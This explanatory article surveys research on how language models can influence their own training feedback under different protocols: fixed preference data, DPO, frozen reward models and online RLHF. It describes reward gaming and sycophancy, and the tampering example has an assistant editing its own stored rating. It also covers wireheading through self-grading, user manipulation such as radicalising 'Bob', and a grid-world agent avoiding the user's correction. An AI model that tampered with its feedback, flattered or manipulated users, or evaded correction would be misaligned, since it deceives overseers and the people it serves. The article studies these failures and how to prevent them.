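# Feedback protocols compared by whether a model can influence its own training signal

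## What it means for a model to influence its own feedback

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece by probability. Developers first train it to predict a large body of existing text, which makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or honest. They then train it on judgments of its answers. Those judgments may come from paid raters, people who use the product, a second AI model, or the model being trained. A *feedback protocol* specifies who or what evaluates a model's outputs, when, and how the results are used in training.

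Feedback protocols differ in how much a model's outputs can change the feedback for reasons unrelated to quality. An answer may flatter the rater or shift the rater's opinions, and a model that can operate a computer may rewrite the file that holds the ratings. Training reinforces whatever behavior preceded a high score, so any of these behaviors can become habitual.

### From a prompt to a changed model

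In a single round of training, the software sends the model a prompt, such as a question about a business plan, and the model answers. The model is called a *policy* in this setting because it assigns a probability to each possible output. An *evaluator* judges the answer, and the software converts the judgment into a number or label, the *feedback signal*. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output probabilities, so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop for ChatGPT and says the company tries to capture in its signals, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

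Human judgment is too slow for a loop that runs many thousands of times. Developers therefore commonly collect a batch of human comparisons and fit a *reward model* to them, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the standard recipe. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the reward model r learns by minimizing

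−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the reward model scores the preferred answer further above the rejected one. The policy π then learns by maximizing

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

in which KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point π_ref. The number β sets the price of moving: a large β keeps the model close to where it began, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and a small one gives it more freedom to chase reward. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the comparisons directly.

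An *AI judge* is a language model that grades answers, usually by following written instructions. *Offline* feedback consists of labels that evaluators gave before training began, while *online* feedback consists of labels they give during training to the current model's outputs. Training is *on-policy* when it uses outputs from the current version of the model. On-policy training can still rely on offline feedback, for example when a reward model built from labels collected before training scores the current model's answers.

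Lambert notes that in the usual set-up, prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model's answer does not determine the next prompt, so each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. This prevents earlier answers from affecting later episodes. There is no such protection when a chatbot learns from the ratings of returning users or when an agent works on a computer.

### Scoring well by being better, and otherwise

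Any scored output affects its own score, because a model would learn nothing from a protocol in which it did not. The narrower question here is whether an output can change the feedback signal other than by being better.

Causal diagrams help make this precise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender system rewarded for the number of clicks it gets. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing users' opinions, since polarizing posts may leave a user agitated and easier to predict. The designers had only the direct path in mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this distinction into a training objective. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if that part is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as a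 person's political beliefs plausibly are. An action then gets credit only for the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had stayed as some default action would have left it.

To test whether a model's answer scored well by influencing its own feedback, one can score it with the evaluator, the stored ratings and the choice of what gets rated kept as they would have been after a neutral answer. If the answer no longer scores well, its original score depended on influence. This test doesn't detect biases the rater already had. A rater who has always mistaken confidence for knowledge will still overrate a confident answer, and only comparing the rating with the answer's actual merit can reveal the error.

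### Four routes and a worked example

The path from answer to update has few parts. An evaluator in state e gives the judgment f_e(y) to output y; the state covers a person's mood and beliefs, or a reward model's weights. The record c turns this judgment into a stored score, c(f_e(y)), and in a sound system it changes nothing. An indicator z(y) equals 1 if the episode counts in training and 0 if it does not. Many training methods also subtract a baseline b, such as a running average of recent scores, so that an output must beat the model's usual performance to become more likely. The push that training gives to an output is then

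push(y) = z(y) · [ c(f_e(y)) − b ]

In the ordinary case, the causal diagram is a single line, output → judgment → record → update. *Evaluator error* leaves the diagram unchanged, but the judgment f_e(y) is higher than the output merits. Each of the other routes adds an arrow from the output. The arrow goes to the evaluator's state e in *evaluator change*, to the record c in *record corruption* (tampering), and to the indicator z in *selection of what is scored*.

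Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant to assess his business plans and rates each reply from 0 to 10. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an accurate reply deserves 8, and a flattering reply, which praises the plan whatever its quality, deserves 5 on average. The baseline is 6. If the owner judges correctly and nothing interferes, the accurate reply gets a push of +2 and the flattering one gets −1, so training moves the model towards accuracy.

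Now suppose the owner likes praise and mistakes it for insight. He gives the flattering reply 9 and the accurate one 7, so the pushes become +3 and +1. He is wrong, but neither he nor the log has changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that standard training on human comparisons may favor answers that win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so it has already affected them by the time they rate it. That effect counts as evaluator error if it ends with the rating, and as a change in the evaluator if it lasts into later ratings.

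A model can make up for an early loss in reward by changing its evaluator. Suppose the owner sees through the first flattering reply and rates it 5, but becomes slightly more convinced of his own genius, so he rates later flattery at 10 and accuracy at 4. After two replies, flattery has a total of 15, against 16 for steady accuracy with an unchanged owner, who rates each accurate reply at 8. After three, flattery leads by 25 to 24. Carroll and colleagues generalize this by using a separate reward function for each cognitive state a person may be in, with the AI system's actions helping to move the person between states. In their example, a system can turn a person named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100 and each later one at +100, so a system that maximizes the total over three or more steps does best by converting him. A shorter horizon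 removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and reduces trust later, and in their model the system that looks only one step ahead is the one that chooses it.

The evaluator may also be software. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyze a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Each kind of object has a setting that determines whether it earns +1 or −1. The agent can flip a setting by standing on it, and visiting the user's square restores the intended values, which favor diamonds. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both to +1 and collect everything. Another agent plans using its current settings and accounts for how changing them would alter its later actions. Its best policy is to avoid the user and gather rocks, because the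 initial settings wrongly favor rocks. Avoiding a correction also influences the evaluator, since its later judgments differ from what they would have been.

In record corruption, the owner's judgment is sound but the stored record of it is altered. Suppose the owner rates two replies at 8 and 5, but the assistant has access to the machine that stores the ratings. The flattering reply, rated 5, comes with a command that adds 4 to its own entry, so its stored score is 9 and the push is +3. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses a formal set-up called the corrupt feedback MDP, which separates the true feedback from the observed feedback that reaches the learner after a corruption function has acted on it. The paper uses "tampering" broadly, to cover both an assistant that reshapes its user's preferences and one that interferes with the stored signal. Restricting the term to the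 stored signal is more useful for comparing protocols, because the two problems need different remedies. Locking the file protects the log but doesn't stop the assistant from reshaping the user's preferences.

A model can influence its feedback through selection even when no score is false. Suppose the accurate reply earns 8 on each of ten plans, while the flattering reply earns 9 on the five good plans and 1 on the five bad ones, for an average of 5. But on the bad plans, the flattered owner leaves satisfied before the rating form appears, so z is 0 and those episodes drop out. The remaining scores average 9. If the trainer averages over counted episodes, flattery now leads by 9 to 8. If the trainer adds up the pushes over all ten plans, accuracy still leads with +20, but flattery's total rises from −10 to +15, so training encourages flattery instead of discouraging it.

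Removing one way for a model to influence its feedback can leave another in place. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding their recommender according to the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the real user's opinions. But the reward now depends on the predictor's accuracy, so any post it overrates will still receive too much reward.

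Two terms describe the behavior that may result. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. OpenAI also includes validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. *Feedback gaming* is raising the feedback signal without improving what the signal should measure. The shop owner's flattering reply is sycophantic regardless of its score, but it is gaming only if it raises the feedback signal. The command that edits the log is gaming but not sycophancy. Sycophancy in a model does not prove that its feedback rewarded that behavior. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that language models also pick up persuasive and manipulative habits by imitating human text.

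### Route, incentive and observed behavior

There are three questions to ask about a model's influence on its own feedback: whether it has a route to influence that feedback, whether the training update rewards using the route, and whether anyone has seen a model use it. Evidence on one of these questions does little to settle the others.

Whether a model can influence its own feedback depends on causal structure. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) proves that a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path leads from its decision through that variable to its reward. There is no such path if, for example, an assistant can edit a log but the log has no effect on training. If a path does exist, it shows only that the reward *can* depend on the variable.

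A model's incentive to influence its own feedback depends on how the training update responds to that influence. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) distinguish update incentives, the direction in which each training step pushes the policy, from convergence incentives, which concern the policy that training approaches in the limit. They observe that the learning algorithm still works when the signal is corrupt, since the policy maximizes the number it receives and fails only by the designer's standard.

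Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, test what changes when a model's grade of its own work determines its reward. They use "wireheading" to mean manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. Suppose some action yields the maximum reward of 1 in every state of the world, and honest work yields at most r_task, which is below 1. They argue that taking the manipulative action at a given step then beats honest work at that step by at least 1 − r_task, however much weight later rewards carry. In the experiment, two small language models answered questions and then graded their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward; in another the models produced the same kind of grade, but the grade had no effect on training.

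When its own grade was the reward on a summarization task, Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of about 0.95 with an accuracy of about 0.05. Accuracy here means overlap with a reference summary, and even a control model that gave no grades scored only about 0.20. The gap between self-grade and accuracy is more informative. It was about 0.92 when the grade counted and about 0.55 when it did not, so much of the inflation was overconfidence that existed without any incentive. Models also did not always neglect the task when the grade counted. Mistral-7B inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 0.75 of the answers right.

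A model may also fail to act on an incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and convergence to a local optimum among the reasons. Influence can also occur without an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained under their objective may still systematically alter the delicate part of the world as a side effect. Their method is safe only if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, which they assume.

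A model can influence its own feedback without intending to. Training raises the probability of whatever scored well, whether or not the model represents the evaluator, the log or the consequences of its answer. Hahm and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing "can you", good ones that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Between answers of similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" in 79.4% of cases. But in 41.21% of the resulting comparison pairs, the chosen answer contained the word and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in 0.12%. Human raters in a follow-up survey produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

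A comparison label doesn't record why the annotator preferred an answer. The reward model trained on these pairs favored the answer containing "AI" in 76.9% of new pairs with otherwise similar content, and training on the comparisons raised the share of the policy's answers containing the word from 0.194 to 1.00. The annotator had ranked the answers on quality, and nobody had altered the recorded rankings. The policy's outputs shaped the reward model through its training data (evaluator change), and the reward model then overrated a worthless feature (evaluator error). The researchers deliberately linked the keyword to quality, so the result shows that this mechanism can occur, but not how often ordinary models meet its conditions. When they made answers with and without the keyword similar in quality, the amplification did not occur.

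## Fixed preference data collected before training

The simplest way to keep a model from influencing its labels is to finish the labeling before training starts. Raters compare pairs of answers, the developer stores their choices, and the dataset does not change during training. The developer can then train the policy directly on the stored pairs, or fit a reward model to them, freeze its weights, and use it to score new answers.

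When preference data is fixed before training, the model cannot change raters' minds or their recorded choices during the run. It may still become sycophantic, because the recorded choices may favor flattery and a frozen reward model makes mistakes that training can exploit.

### Training directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, starts from the usual problem of maximizing reward minus β times the distance from π_ref. That problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

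π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β ln(π*/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. When this expression replaces the reward in the reward model's loss, the shared term cancels, which leaves the DPO loss:

−log σ( β ln[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β ln[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

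At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so the loss is about 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63.

Nobody scores the current model's outputs during training, so they cannot affect the evaluator, the record or the choice of what counts. The policy still learns mistakes in the labels, but it can't discover new ones by trial and error. However, the loss depends only on the difference between its terms for the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that no rater compared.

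### Optimizing against a frozen reward model

With a frozen reward model, the policy writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. The scoring rule stays fixed as long as the policy cannot access the computer that runs it. But the policy can produce answers unlike any in the dataset, and *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward model fitted to limited feedback assigns inaccurate rewards to unfamiliar inputs. If one of those rewards is too high, training reinforces the answer that received it.

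In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a policy is optimized further against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

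The researchers measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. When they sampled n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, a method called best-of-n, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

For reinforcement learning, the last term was b·log d instead. The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and data. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

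More comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL distance as one with 1.2 billion. Penalizing KL distance, the standard safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

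Training a model directly on preference data does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length, a common source of inflated scores, did not eliminate the overoptimization.

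Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

s · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here s is the spread of true reward among possible answers, K the KL distance the policy may move, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further helps up to a point, beyond which the data contain no more information to exploit and further optimization risks fitting the proxy's errors. The limit grows very slowly with data. If p is 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 24%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

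These experiments replace people with a gold model, so they measure how far two models diverge. Whether this divergence leads to flattery depends on what human raters reward.

### What raters preferred

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or assertive, and a regression used these features to predict the human choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6%. The crowdworkers also favored more truthful answers.

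The researchers then tested the preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared an answer that endorsed the user's mistake with answers that corrected it. The preference model favored the sycophantic answer over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favored a correction with an explanation over the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it favored the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive, since each had the highest score among 4,096 candidates rated by another preference model. The result therefore shows how a scorer may fail under heavy optimization, but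 gives little evidence of its error rate on ordinary answers.

Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. With best-of-n selection from a different starting model, answers repeated the user's mistakes less often and depended less on the user's stated beliefs.

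A larger comparison found a weaker preference for agreement that varied by dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader rate how agreeable the answers were in three human preference datasets. For each dataset, they subtracted the share of pairs where people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share where they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right, and agreeing in those cases isn't sycophancy. But for false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The researchers add that a dataset full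 of correct claims could favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded.

### How optimization enlarges a small bias

A modest preference for agreement can have a large effect on a policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how large. They start from the same exact solution as DPO but write β for the *inverse* of the price on KL distance, so in their notation a larger β means stronger optimization. The optimized policy is

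π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp( β r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Let A equal 1 if an answer endorses a false belief the user has expressed, and 0 if it does not. Their first theorem gives the change in the share of agreeing answers:

share after − share before = Cov( A, exp(βr) ) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the others, and this comparison alone determines the direction of change.

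Suppose 30% of the base model's answers agree with a user's false belief, each agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than each correction, and β is 2. Agreeing answers then have a relative weight of exp(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.72, against 1 for corrections. The weighted totals are 0.30 × 2.72 ≈ 0.82 for agreement and 0.70 for correction, which sum to 1.52. The new share of agreeing answers is 0.82 / 1.52, or about 54%. The theorem gives the same result, since the covariance is 0.30 × 0.70 × 1.72 ≈ 0.36, and dividing it by 1.52 gives an increase of 24 percentage points.

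With β at 4, the share would be 76%. But if only 1% of the base model's answers had agreed, β at 2 would raise the share to just 2.7%, because the optimizer would have little agreement to amplify.

Under weak optimization, whether agreement becomes more common depends only on the average rewards of agreeing answers and corrections, but under strong optimization, rare high scores can reverse the outcome. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 99% of corrections earn 0 and 1% earn 10. Agreement has the higher average reward, and it becomes more common when the optimization strength β is 0.1. At β = 1, the few corrections that earn 10 outweigh the rest, and agreement declines. A test at one optimization strength may therefore wrongly predict whether agreement rises or falls at another.

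The reward gap comes from the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias as the log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over pairs of such answers. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward. The gap of 0.5 in the example above corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. If the reward model fits imperfectly, the raters' bias guarantees a gap in favor of agreement only if it exceeds a bound set by the fitting error.

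The kind of answer that wins more often can still receive a lower average learned reward. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections with probability 0.6, and the other 5% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.08, so the learned reward slightly favors correction.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures offer only mixed support. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers in an open setting, strongly favored agreement with false moral claims, but the overall preference for agreement was larger in hh-rlhf. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of raters having written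 the prompts.

### The agreement penalty and its tests

To stop the amplification, Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that works is

λ = max{ 0, (1/β) · ln( m₁ / m₀ ) }

where m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. In the worked example λ is ½ · ln(2.72) = 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and returns the share to 30%. They prove that, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the base model, the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary optimized one. The rest of what the reward model teaches stays as intact as possible.

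The penalty leaves the original 30% in place. It also requires software that can detect when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it, even if the endorsement is little more than selective framing. The detector then becomes part of the evaluator, and the policy can exploit its errors just as it exploits the reward model's. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection by subtracting a similar signal.

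The researchers tested the amplification using questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, so tone may explain some of the gap.

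They then split the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement or correction, and applied best-of-n selection to a separate model. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the first group and decreased on the second. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point. On most prompts, though, the reward favored correction, so the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts and how strongly the reward favors one response over the other.

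### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Preference data can also make a model sycophantic without visibly rewarding agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with public training data and intermediate versions. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with a short remark such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

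In almost half of the DPO pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model's sycophancy rate was 22.5 times the smaller model's. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 further training runs with different pairs of writers, the log-ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

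If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the implicit reward in DPO that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models give to an answer. Training then favors whatever the first model does more often than the second, including behavior that never appears in the dataset. Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model giving in when challenged. Preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.93% against 6.41%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

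This is a problem for the part of Shapira and colleagues' account about labeler bias, but not for their covariance theorem, which holds for any reward. Their link from raters to reward assumes unlimited data on each prompt, whereas OLMo 3 learned from a finite set of preference pairs and applied what it learned to different prompts.

Stored data can be audited before training, but an audit can miss a signal of this kind. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues estimated how each comparison in Anthropic's dataset affected a reward model's errors on a small trusted set. Human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. The method is designed to find individual bad labels. Blank and colleagues used a different method to remove up to 60,000 suspicious pairs from OLMo 3's data, but sycophancy did not fall. *Shaping & Monitoring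 Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports that removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

In other tests, preference training contributed much less to sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families, before and after preference training. Sycophancy rose in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

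Both studies tested whether a model abandons correct answers when challenged, and both found that Tülu 3, another open model, did so somewhat less often after its original DPO stage. However, DPO raised Tülu 3's score by 7.2 points in Yang and colleagues' test of agreement with users' opinions. The studies differ on OLMo 3, whose rate of abandoning correct answers rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% in Yang and colleagues' test. Their challenges escalated to detailed rebuttals with citations, while Blank and colleagues used single sentences. The heavier pressure may already have overturned most of the answers that DPO would have made vulnerable, but neither study tested this. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 on pairs from the large and small Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. How a developer constructs the pairs therefore seems to matter more than whether they use preference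 training.

### How influence returns between training runs

A dataset is fixed only for one run, and an earlier version of the same model often wrote the stored answers. The keyword that Hahm and colleagues planted spread in this way, from a model's own answers into the reward model fitted to them. The OLMo 3 results show that who wrote the answers also matters in a real training pipeline, although the pairs behind most of the increase came from another developer's Qwen models, not from earlier versions of OLMo.

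The same influence may reach a model before preference training begins. Yang and colleagues note that much of the fine-tuning data in their three model families came from leading commercial models, which had themselves gone through preference training. Some of the sycophancy they attribute to fine-tuning may therefore originate in another model's preference data. They could not trace it because the commercial developers don't publish their methods. In a preliminary check, a dataset of human preferences activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy less strongly than either the fine-tuning data or the preference data did. Training a model on text it didn't write, known as off-policy training, can also bypass its safe habits.

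If raters consult a model while comparing answers, its misjudgments can also enter the labels. If that model is related to the one in training, the two may share blind spots. Min and colleagues observe that developers already use AI models to assist or replace human raters, and that such feedback can still fail. GPT-4.1 selected the preferred and rejected answers in nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy that the full dataset did. Blank and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the wider mix of models that wrote the answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 judges answers. It also doesn't show how AI advice changes a human rater's choices. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers had no fact-checking tools, so their errors were those of unaided raters.

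Refreshing the dataset between releases turns these influences into a loop. The released model writes new answers, raters compare them, and the developer fits a new reward model to the results. The model thus helps shape the next reward model, even though it cannot do so within any single training run. If each release in the earlier example became the base for the next, with the same rater bias and strength of optimization, the share of answers endorsing the false belief would rise from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. These figures are calculated, not measured. A refresh can also work in the opposite direction, because new comparisons can show raters the answers that exploited the old reward model, which a fixed dataset cannot do. If raters recognize the flaw, the next reward model can penalize it.

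## Online RLHF with human raters scoring new answers

In online reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects new preference data during training instead of between releases. People compare answers the current model has just written, and their choices change the reward model used to train it next.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an early version in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They train the best policy they can and have crowdworkers compare its answers. They then add the new comparisons to the old ones, train new reward models on the combined data, use those to train new policies, and start again. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this project and Meta's Llama 2 typically repeated the loop about once a week.

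The loop can also run much faster. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update both models after every 64 comparisons. The policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two answers per prompt. The software adjusts the reward model to fit these choices and then adjusts the policy. When it sets an answer y against another answer y′, the signal for y is

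p(y beats y′) − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive constant that keeps performance from collapsing partway through training. Leaving ε aside, an answer with a predicted 70% chance of winning gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Most of the pairs that train the policy never reach a rater. The immediate evaluator is still a reward model, but one that human choices keep revising.

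With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the best version of this method matched an offline method that used 200,000. A reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for human raters and also judged the finished policies. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a policy learns to score well with that reward model. If the reward model had a consistent bias, the policy would presumably learn it just as quickly.

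### What the policy can now affect

In the online loop, the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, which doesn't happen with fixed data. The policy can therefore change its evaluator even if no rater's opinion changes. If the policy stops producing some kind of answer, raters stop comparing it, and the reward model must rely on old labels for it. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's answers, which limits the variety of the data. They partly countered this by collecting answers from several versions of the model at once.

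The policy's outputs also affect which answers people check. In the best version of Asghari and colleagues' method, a hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer would win, and the rater sees the pair on which their predictions vary most. This avoids wasting labels on uninformative pairs, such as "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which the model produced when asked whether a comment was positive or negative. But if all the networks overrate an answer in the same way, they agree about it, and a person is less likely to check it.

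Raters may change too, as they see more of a model's work. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) offers indirect evidence that their judgments are easy to disturb. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Earlier experiments that Wu cites found that such swaps can affect people's later choices. The experimenter made the swaps, so Wu's study doesn't show that a model's answers have this effect on raters.

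Online RLHF does not by itself let a model corrupt the record of raters' choices, because a model that only writes text has no access to that record. But Wu's result suggests that asking raters to confirm their recorded choices would be a poor way to detect tampering.

### What fresh labels repair

The error in a reward model's score has two parts:

reward − merit = (reward − rater's judgment) + (rater's judgment − merit)

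Suppose an answer deserves 5, raters would give it 7, and the reward model gives it 9. Once the policy starts producing such answers, raters give them 7, and the next reward model can learn to do the same, which removes 2 of the 4 points of error. More labels from the same raters won't remove the other 2 points unless the raters learn to judge better.

Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring examples. They hoped to fix this by collecting comparisons of answers from policies trained to score highly. To test the idea, they trained two policies of 52 billion parameters with the same settings and the same amount of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from their original dataset. The other used an even mixture of original comparisons, comparisons of answers that a reward model had picked as the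 best of several, and comparisons of answers from online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, but crowdworkers had also supplied the training labels, so the test could not reveal errors they shared.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much exploitation remains after several rounds. As in the experiments on frozen reward models, a larger "gold" model replaced the human raters. It had 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy reached a KL distance of about 200 from its starting point. After four rounds of relabeling, with each policy restarted from the original model, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and a small amount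 of overoptimization persisted in every design they tried.

Training on both old and new comparisons worked better than training only on the latest ones. Restarting the policy each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover after exploiting an earlier reward model. New labels correct the reward model but don't automatically undo what the policy has already learned from the reward model's mistakes.

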